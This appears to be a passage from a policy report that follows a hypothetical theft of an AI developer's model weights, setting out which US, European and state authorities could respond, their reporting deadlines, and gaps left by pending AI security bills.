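By the end of the first day, a sensible developer would have called the FBI and CISA, and perhaps warned its competitors about the intruder's methods. The 2015 law protects that warning if the developer sends it by December 11. CISA can offer to help search the network, but the developer can refuse. Even if the CIRCIA rule were in force, the developer would have two more days to report.

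The FBI can get a warrant to search for evidence of the crime, which helps catch the thief but does not put agents in charge of the developer's network. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the June order made prosecuting AI-assisted crime a priority under existing laws. The Energy Secretary can order backup generators to run in a power emergency, but cannot decide which computers they should serve.

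The task force may be most valuable for bringing everyone onto one call. Clayton has access to intelligence on foreign hackers, and Michael can speak for the Pentagon. But if the developer's lawyers objected to sharing its records with PJM, the task force could only try to persuade them.

Suppose the developer establishes on the second day that the weights have been stolen. If it has signed the European code of practice, it should report the theft to the European Union within five days. European officials could therefore hear about a theft in Virginia before any American agency does. California officials might not be told at all, because the state's law, as enacted, counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

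Hospitals that use the model need to know whether it is still safe. The intruder might have altered it, and someone can now run a copy without the safeguards. The hospitals' contracts may entitle them to a warning, but no federal official clearly has the authority to order one.

The Commerce Department could restrict foreign access to the model, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but that would not affect a copy on the thief's computers.

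The power came back days ago, and the developer wants to restart its training run. The PJM grid would be safer if someone first confirmed that the intruder could no longer control the chips. The utility knows how to reconnect the building but cannot inspect the software. CISA might be able to inspect it, if it had the staff and the developer agreed.

The pending bills would fill only some of these gaps. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the company, where they might hear about the intruder in the first hour. The Secure AI Act and the MONITOR Act focus mainly on the period before release, so they would help less if someone had already stolen a public model. The Kill Switch Act's reporting deadline would fall a week after this example ends. None of the five bills appears to require an AI developer to share information with a grid operator.
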